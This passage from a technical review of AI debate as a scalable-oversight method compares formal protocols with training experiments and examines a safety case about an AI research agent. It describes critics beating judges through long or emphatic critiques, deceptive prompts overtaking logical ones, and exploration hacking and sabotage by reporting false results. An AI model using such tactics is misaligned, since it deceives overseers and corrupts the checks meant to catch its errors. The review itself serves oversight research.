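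The 150-word limit probably matters more. Without it, the DeepMind Bob also beat its judge, and the Qwen debaters could write up to 768 tokens a turn, several times as much. The judge's strength matters too, since a weaker judge was beaten sooner in both studies. But nobody has run the two set-ups with only one of these factors changed.

The disagreement over whether Bob needs training is harder to resolve. In preliminary experiments at DeepMind, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and the researchers concluded that training Bob alongside Alice was essential. Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from an unoptimised critic. Differences in method could explain the conflicting results. Over a long training run, Alice can learn a trick that works against an unchanging critic on every problem, which she can't learn when the method only selects among 50 solutions to one problem.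 Wells and colleagues most want to add a training run with a fixed critic as a comparison.

### Rewarding critics for being right

Bob benefits from false accusations because only the judge he is trying to sway checks them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a system in which one part writes mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, looks for flaws in them. A further check, called meta-verification, assesses whether the reported flaws are real, which greatly reduced the number of invented ones. Training alternates between the two parts, so a better verifier leads to better proofs, and harder proofs then help improve the verifier. The developers could label these harder proofs without human annotators by using more computation for checking.

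This is not a zero-sum debate, because the verifier doesn't gain when a proof fails. The setup addresses the problem that Wells and colleagues found, but leaves open the question of who checks the meta-verifier. That question is less of a concern in mathematics than it would be for a contract or a research plan.

In their unsuccessful attempt at prover-estimator debate, Guan and Hou also rewarded Bob for accuracy instead of for winning. They penalised him by (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is his probability for a subclaim and *y* is 1 if a larger model judges the subclaim true and 0 if not. Their experiment therefore didn't test the zero-sum reward in the theorem. Bob also didn't already give good probabilities when the experiment began, and they now recommend training him to do that before he debates Alice.

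### Persuasion that carries over to new questions

A year before these studies, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared training for persuasion with training for truth by changing the debaters' prompts rather than the models' weights. The method starts with 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The instructions compete in debates about QuALITY stories. After each tournament, the worse half of each family drops out and a language model writes variations on the rest.

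One version selected instructions for persuasion, so an instruction scored by beating its opponent. The other selected for truth, so two instructions scored together when the judge found the right answer. The researchers compared judge accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones. The gap was up to 13.94 percentage points smaller with selection for persuasion, and accuracy on the new questions was often as good or better. The advantage was clearest with very few questions. With 100 questions and a 32-billion-parameter model, selection for truth had a slightly smaller gap.

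Kenton and colleagues also found a smaller gap between performance on training problems and on new ones when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the true answers. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap widened far more with true answers. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A small gap therefore isn't necessarily good news, because persuasion can generalise well by exploiting those weaknesses.

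In the study by Reedi and colleagues, the judge's accuracy on new questions suggests that hacking wasn't the main effect. One example run is a warning sign, however, because the logical instructions led for most of the 20 generations but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two.

### Games with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies

Theorists have also asked whether debaters can find an equilibrium when each has a huge number of possible replies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that two players repeat *T* times, choosing each time from *N* replies. If a reply is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

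They measure learning by regret, which is the total payoff a player could have had by giving the same best reply every time, minus the total it actually had. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Standard methods for reducing regret this way take time at least proportional to *N*, which makes them too slow to be useful here.

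The solution is to assume an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In practice, a trained language model plays this role. An exact oracle isn't enough, because in the worst case any efficient method that relies on it has regret of order √*N*, or 2⁵⁰⁰. Adding random noise to the payoffs before the oracle chooses fixes this by making the choice harder for an opponent to predict and exploit.

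With noise, the regret is of order √(*T* ln *N*), a result that goes back to Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2005. For 1,000-bit replies, ln *N* is only about 693, so about 277,000 debates would bring the average regret down to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constant factors. The main new theorem in the 2023 paper also controls a second kind of regret, which matters for games that aren't zero-sum, but the older result is enough for debate.

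The calculation counts each call to the oracle as one step, although finding the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ replies is most of what training has to achieve. Chen and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-3.5 on 100 easy QuALITY questions, without training any model. They added noise to the judge's feedback, made the debaters' replies more random, or did both. Only the combination gave significantly more correct verdicts than ordinary debate (*p* = 0.045, one-sided test). This is weak evidence, because correcting for the testing of three versions would remove the significance.

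### Learning from a judge with unknown standards

The repeated game has fixed payoffs, and the theory assumes that its equilibrium gives the right answer. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that must instead infer the judge's standards from its verdicts, and give an example in which opposing each other is a poor way for the debaters to learn.

Alice gives an answer and one of two arguments, and Bob gives one of two replies. On one special question, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever Alice and Bob argue, but the debaters don't know beforehand whether that verdict is "yes" or "no". The answer to every other question is "no", and Bob can refute only one of Alice's two arguments for it. She can't tell in advance which one.

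Debaters who cooperate to find the right answers make at most one mistake, because they always answer "no" to the ordinary questions and learn the answer to the special one from a single verdict.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob are opponents, and Alice wants the best possible guarantee on how many debates she loses. On a series of new ordinary questions, she has to guess which argument is sound, so no strategy can guarantee that she expects to lose fewer than half. If she ignores all earlier verdicts and tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up, she still expects to lose at most half her debates, so she is playing optimally by this standard. But if the special question comes up every time, she will keep being wrong half the time, however many debates she has.

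The fault lies mostly in the standard. An Alice who remembered the verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case guarantee but get that question wrong only once. Ordinary training rewards Alice after each debate, so it would favour this Alice over the coin-tosser. The cooperative version also assumes that the debaters already aim at the truth, which the training is supposed to teach them. Two models that shared a reward for the judge's approval would have an incentive to fool the judge together.

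Their examples with an unreliable judge are harder to dismiss. Suppose the correct answer to every question is the same, but the debaters don't know what it is. On each question, one of the four combinations of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Cooperating debaters who argue at random get the right verdict three quarters of the time. If they follow the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many questions they debate.

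Then suppose that in a random third of the debates, the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters argue. The chance of a right verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts no longer contain any information about the answer. The debaters are wrong half the time, and more training can't help them. Lechner and colleagues chose these errors to cancel the signal exactly. The errors that the lone Alice exploited at DeepMind, by contrast, depended on what she argued.

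## What the cases share, and whether theory led the experiments

Every formal protocol replaces a question that the judge can't answer with a smaller one that the judge can. The protocols differ in how powerful the debaters may be and what kind of argument an honest Alice needs. In the table, *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim, ρ is the sensitivity of each split to errors, *K* is the sensitivity of a whole program to changes in people's answers, and ε is the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the result.

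| Protocol | Power of the debaters | Problems covered | Cost to the judge | Main assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate game, 2018 | Unlimited | PSPACE | Reading a debate of polynomial length, or a few bits of it | The judge is right about the last step | An honest Bob may be unable to find the error |
| Cross-examination, 2020 | Unlimited | NEXP | Polynomial reading | Copies of Alice can't communicate, and Bob can predict their answers | No single Bob beats every liar |
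| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Polynomial for the honest side, unlimited for the liar | NP with human judgement as an oracle, or MA if answers vary | One question to a person, or order *K*² questions if answers vary | Alice can write out every step | Many arguments are too long to write out |
| Prover-estimator debate, corrected 2026 | Bob needs a polynomial factor more than Alice | Questions with a stable argument for the right answer | One verdict per debate, order ρ^*d* debates | Alice knows the answer to every subclaim | Correct but fragile arguments lose |
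| Debate by sampling, 2026 | Unlimited for a lying Alice, modest for Bob if the rule is simple | Questions with a stable argument for the right answer | One verdict per debate, order ρ^*d* debates | People judge the final claims correctly | Correct but fragile arguments lose |
| One prover, 2026 | Limited with hashing, unlimited with rewinding | Robust computations | Order 1/ε answers | A few wrong answers don't change the result | Sampling gains nothing if one answer decides the result |

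Cross-examination kept the recursion and unlimited debaters of the 2018 game but lost the guarantee that one honest Bob can beat every liar. Doubly-efficient debate restored that guarantee for honest debaters with limited computing power, but it dropped recursion, and Li and colleagues consider the computation this requires infeasible in most cases. Prover-estimator debate brought recursion back, but it works only for sturdy arguments, has no guarantees for single questions, and does not let Bob argue. Debate by sampling recovered the guarantee for single questions but still needs sturdy arguments. The single-prover protocols removed Bob.

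All the protocols still depend on people to judge the last question correctly, though some versions tolerate random disagreement or a small fraction of shared mistakes.

### What would count as guidance

Theorists and experimenters in this field cite one another, and some people do both kinds of work. Neither fact shows that a theorem changed an experiment. Theory guided an experiment if at least one of these is true:

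- The experimenters chose a feature of the design because a theorem recommended it.
- A formal model predicted a failure before anyone saw it.
- The experimenters measured a quantity because the theory names it.

Fitting the theory isn't enough for a design to pass this test, because most features of debate also have an obvious practical purpose. The 2018 proposal, for example, borrowed self-play from programs that learn board games, and the theorems about best play don't depend on how the debaters learned. Kenton and colleagues train one model in both roles. They weigh the choice on practical grounds, since the roles may interfere with each other's learning but separate models would take twice the memory.

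The commitment rule comes closer to being a case where theory led the experiments. The PSPACE proof works only because debaters must stand by their earlier claims, and in the 2018 pixel experiment, liars won more often when the researchers dropped that rule. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* uses this kind of game again and adds a consultancy baseline, in which a single player selects what the judge sees. Some of its judges can see which answer a player has proposed. It also varies how hard the players optimise by using quantilizers, which pick at random among the best moves instead of always taking the top one.

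The 2018 design also included a rule against a failure that appeared in training eight years later. Under that rule, a debater who abandons a line of argument should lose. The Qwen critic exploited the lack of such a rule when it first agreed with Alice and then condemned her solution in its last turn.

Recursion allows a short debate to stand in for a huge argument, yet almost no experiment uses it. Researchers at Anthropic and New York University deliberately rejected it in a research agenda quoted in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. In their design, judges evaluate the whole exchange rather than a tree of claims, and the verdict doesn't depend on any single point. They expected this to make debate "less brittle", but accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to settle and others might be impossible. They also let a debate end undecided if neither side made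 a complete case, so that a judge would not have to rule on an obfuscated argument. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, which went no better than training without a critic.

Anthropic's experiments moved even further from the formal models. The debaters wrote without seeing each other's arguments, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. The clearest gain came from training the judge, which the theorems treat as fixed. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the accuracy of a judge who saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

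None of the main experiments has used cross-examination with separate copies either.

Experimenters have rarely measured the quantities in the theory. Nobody has estimated ρ for a set of real arguments, or how often people misjudge the small claims at the end of a recursive debate. Most studies instead ask whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gives the reasoning: if models get better at refuting arguments as fast as they get better at making them, stronger debaters should lead to better verdicts. This reasoning goes back to the 2018 paper, which conjectured but did not prove that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

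The usual baseline, consultancy, also comes from practice. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the story experiments, describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback.

Elasky and colleagues came closer to the theory when they measured whether a critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the same experiments, calls this difference the classifier gap. It also raises the possibility that a critic from the judge's model family misses the same errors as the judge. The formal models do not represent such shared failures to spot errors.

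The number of rounds is the one variable that both theorists and experimenters study. It made little difference in most free-text experiments, but Arcadia Alignment found that extra rounds helped where selection had begun to exploit the judge.

### The theorists' advice to experimenters

In an appendix to the corrected paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend three changes to experiments:

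- **Different roles.** Alice should propose a solution and give evidence for it, while Bob looks for flaws and assesses how plausible the evidence is. In much of the earlier work, the debaters differed only in who spoke first.
- **Explicit probabilities.** Developers can sample a model's answer several times, or read off the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Both debaters could go through Alice's argument this way, one step at a time, to show where they disagree.
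- **More training for Bob.** Bob should receive several updates for each of Alice's, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who is close to his best reply.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different roles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilities for subclaims | No | No | Yes |
| More training for Bob | No, about equal | No training, only selection | Yes, five updates to one |
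| Recursion | No | No | Yes |

Guan and Hou followed all of this advice, and their experiment is the clearest case of theory guiding practice. They set out to build what the theory described, and they cite the 2025 safety case's suggestion that developers fine-tune a language model through such a debate. Theory had shaped an experiment this directly at least once before, when researchers added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 because their theorem about very large games called for it.

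An experiment can follow a theorem closely and still test it poorly. Guan and Hou's models were too weak to split claims sensibly. Guan and Hou also had several checks vote on each final claim, to reflect the stability requirement. Voting makes the verdict on that claim more reliable, but stability depends on how the verdicts combine, so an argument that needs every subclaim to be true is just as fragile after the vote.

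In the DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues follow only the advice about roles, and they give a practical reason. They wanted a model that produces solutions, whereas earlier training studies had assigned each debater an answer to defend. They average eight verdicts from the judge, but this measures the judge's uncertainty about the final answer, not Bob's uncertainty about each step.

One of their prompts for Bob gives him nearly the role of estimator. It tells him not to call the solution correct if he finds no error, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it". Instead, he should tell the judge which part needs the most attention. But Bob received no reward for pointing to the right part. After training, he behaved the same way under this prompt as under the one that told him to confirm correct solutions.

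The evidence on training Bob more is mixed. In DeepMind's experiments, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, which is a reason to train him. But without a word limit, Bob learned to win by writing at length, and more training would probably have made him better at it. The advice to train Bob more assumes that his best reply is to expose the flaw in Alice's argument, which isn't true if a longer critique works better.

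Prover-estimator debate would remove this trick, because its Bob states probabilities instead of writing critiques for the judge. DeepMind's Bob was also better at recognising errors than at convincing the judge of them, and an estimator would only need to recognise them. Alice could still mislead the judge about the last claim. Nobody has published a test of prover-estimator debate with models as capable as DeepMind's.

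Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that developers could tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, which falls below a known threshold if she is often wrong. This requires a reliable judge and a Bob who plays close to his best reply. In the DeepMind runs without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, a steady reward could have meant that both had stopped learning or that both were improving at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues had to play earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other to find out.

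They also required Alice to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. This format resembles the written-out steps of doubly-efficient debate, but without an opponent. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. This result doesn't count against the formal protocol, in which the steps are useful because Bob points to the false one.

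### Which came first

There is a good case that theory led the experiments. The 2018 paper introduced the game together with its complexity analysis, and later experiments kept the opposed debaters and the weaker judge. The DeepMind training study also gives its debaters the different roles that the theorists recommend. Many of the same people have worked on both the theory and the experiments. Geoffrey Irving helped write the 2018 paper, the rules for human debates, both efficient protocols and the safety case. Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on both efficient protocols and the DeepMind study. Jacob Pfau worked on the safety case, the training runs with Qwen debaters and Arcadia Alignment's experiments.

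The citations suggest a weaker influence. The DeepMind study cites only one theoretical work on debate, the 2018 paper, as the source of the zero-sum game. It cites neither of the efficient protocols, although Brown-Cohen co-wrote the study and both protocol papers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* likewise uses the general argument for debate as motivation, then says that researchers must validate debate empirically. Guan and Hou take their design from the theory, but they describe the 2018 theorem as a result about polynomial-time debaters, when it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

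Theory has been more useful for explaining results afterwards. Kenton and colleagues say their judge's task, deciding whether a final answer was right, removes some of the advantage theorists had envisioned for debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also used the idea of soundness to defend a Bob who attacks every solution.

The theory and the experiments may instead have developed mostly separately. The main training runs use one critique, sometimes followed by one or two replies, without recursion or probabilities for subclaims. Their worst problem was that the judge was swayed by long or emphatic critiques, a weakness that none of the formal models describes. Arcadia Alignment says it wants to bridge "the gap from theory to the alignment tasks we care about", which implies the gap still exists.

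But the separation partly reflects what theory can cover. In her interview on AXRP, Barnes said that researchers can prove things about the structure of the game but still don't know whether the person at the end will make the right decision. They can't settle that with a proof, though they can design a protocol that limits how much persuasive text reaches the judge.

The strongest evidence that practice led theory comes from the human debates at OpenAI, although the solution to the problem they exposed came from complexity theory. On AXRP, Barnes recalled that liars kept changing what their words meant. She wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but there were too many to write down. She discussed this with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism for a complexity class, and suggested putting the question to a version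 of the debater that didn't know what came later.

Obfuscated arguments have a similar history. Theorists already knew that the best strategy might be too hard to compute, but the idea that a liar could cause this on purpose emerged only from experiments with human debaters. Theorists then designed doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate largely in response.

The evidence fits a close exchange between theory and experiment up to 2020, while one small team both held the debates and wrote the proofs, and a looser one afterwards. Theorists have since worked mainly on the problem that the human debates exposed, while experimenters have mostly tested simpler games that the theorems don't cover. The language-model experiments have so far had little effect on theory, and none of the protocols in the table was a response to a critic who wins by writing more.

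### Proofs in a safety case

Theorems matter more to the safety case by Buhl and colleagues than they have to most experiments. They describe it as the first detailed sketch of its kind to rest mainly on theory about training rather than test results. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre.

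| Claim | What a proof must show | What experiments and other checks must show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the models close to the best equilibrium | Such a pair of models exists, and Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice | Training has levelled off, and the models aren't avoiding strategies that would win |
| Near that equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong | Debate gives almost the same answers as the full tree of arguments | People, and models that imitate them, judge the final claims well, and small errors don't change the result |
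| The error rate stays low during use | Nothing | Developers keep training the system on its actual work, and do so often enough |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Nothing | Sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could carry out |

The proof for the second claim compares debate with an imaginary procedure, *M*, rather than directly with the truth. *M* expands every argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge every ending. Running *M* would take far too much computation, so debate is used to reach its answers with less. Whether *M* would find the truth is a separate question, because a liar might, for example, change the meaning of a word between branches. Buhl and colleagues point out that cross-examination prevents this but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

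They leave some evidence boxes in their diagram blank. One is for evidence that small errors don't change *M*'s answers. Another is for evidence that exploration hacking, in which a model holds back winning strategies during training, is the main thing that could keep training from reaching the right equilibrium. They call their belief about this "mostly a hunch".

They do suggest tests for exploration hacking. In one, developers hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't holding back. The DeepMind researchers did something similar when they matched a fixed Alice against later Bobs. But those Bobs had trained against a changing Alice, so they hadn't searched for that particular Alice's weaknesses.

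Buhl and colleagues wrote in May 2025, before prover-estimator debate was published, and listed both proofs as future work. The theorem published the next month was wrong, so a developer who completed the safety case that year would have based it on a false result. The July 2026 correction provides a valid theorem and leaves the structure of the argument unchanged, but it makes the first two claims harder to establish.

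The first claim now requires training to come extremely close to equilibrium. For an argument with ρ = 4 and three splits, the corrected paper guarantees that Alice is right on 95% of questions only if neither debater could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing its strategy, on a scale where the final stake is 1. The guarantee also requires Alice to have a stable argument on all but about 4 questions in 100,000, and to know the answers to all her subclaims equally often. If payoffs typically varied by 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring their average to a precision of 0.00004 would take more than six million debates.

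The second claim is weaker because the corrected theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level of the tree. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a 1% chance of error in each final claim could become up to a 64% chance of a wrong answer to the main question. In this worst case, the errors occur together in the most damaging way, which a bias that most people share could cause.

Buhl and colleagues treat stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because they expect the system to give no answer when there is no stable argument. In the published protocol, however, Alice always answers "yes" or "no", so developers would need to add a rule for withholding her answer. Buhl and colleagues also hoped for a protocol that doesn't need stability at all. Li and colleagues have since shown that no such protocol can be efficient if it treats human judgement as a black box.

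The fourth claim has a different weakness, because the theorem limits only the average error rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and is wrong 0.1% of the time. That could mean one bad action in every run, which might be harmless, or 999 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Frequent retraining might interrupt the bad run, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a run.

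Debate by sampling fits this part of the safety case better, because its guarantee holds for each question. Buhl and colleagues plan to hold several debates about each finished paper and to use the paper only if it passes all of them. With ρ = 4 and three splits, about 290 debates would cut a false paper's chance of passing to 1%. But if people misjudged 1% of the final claims at random, a sound paper would pass all 290 only about 5% of the time. Experimenters would have to measure how often people misjudge these small final claims before developers could set a sensible pass mark.
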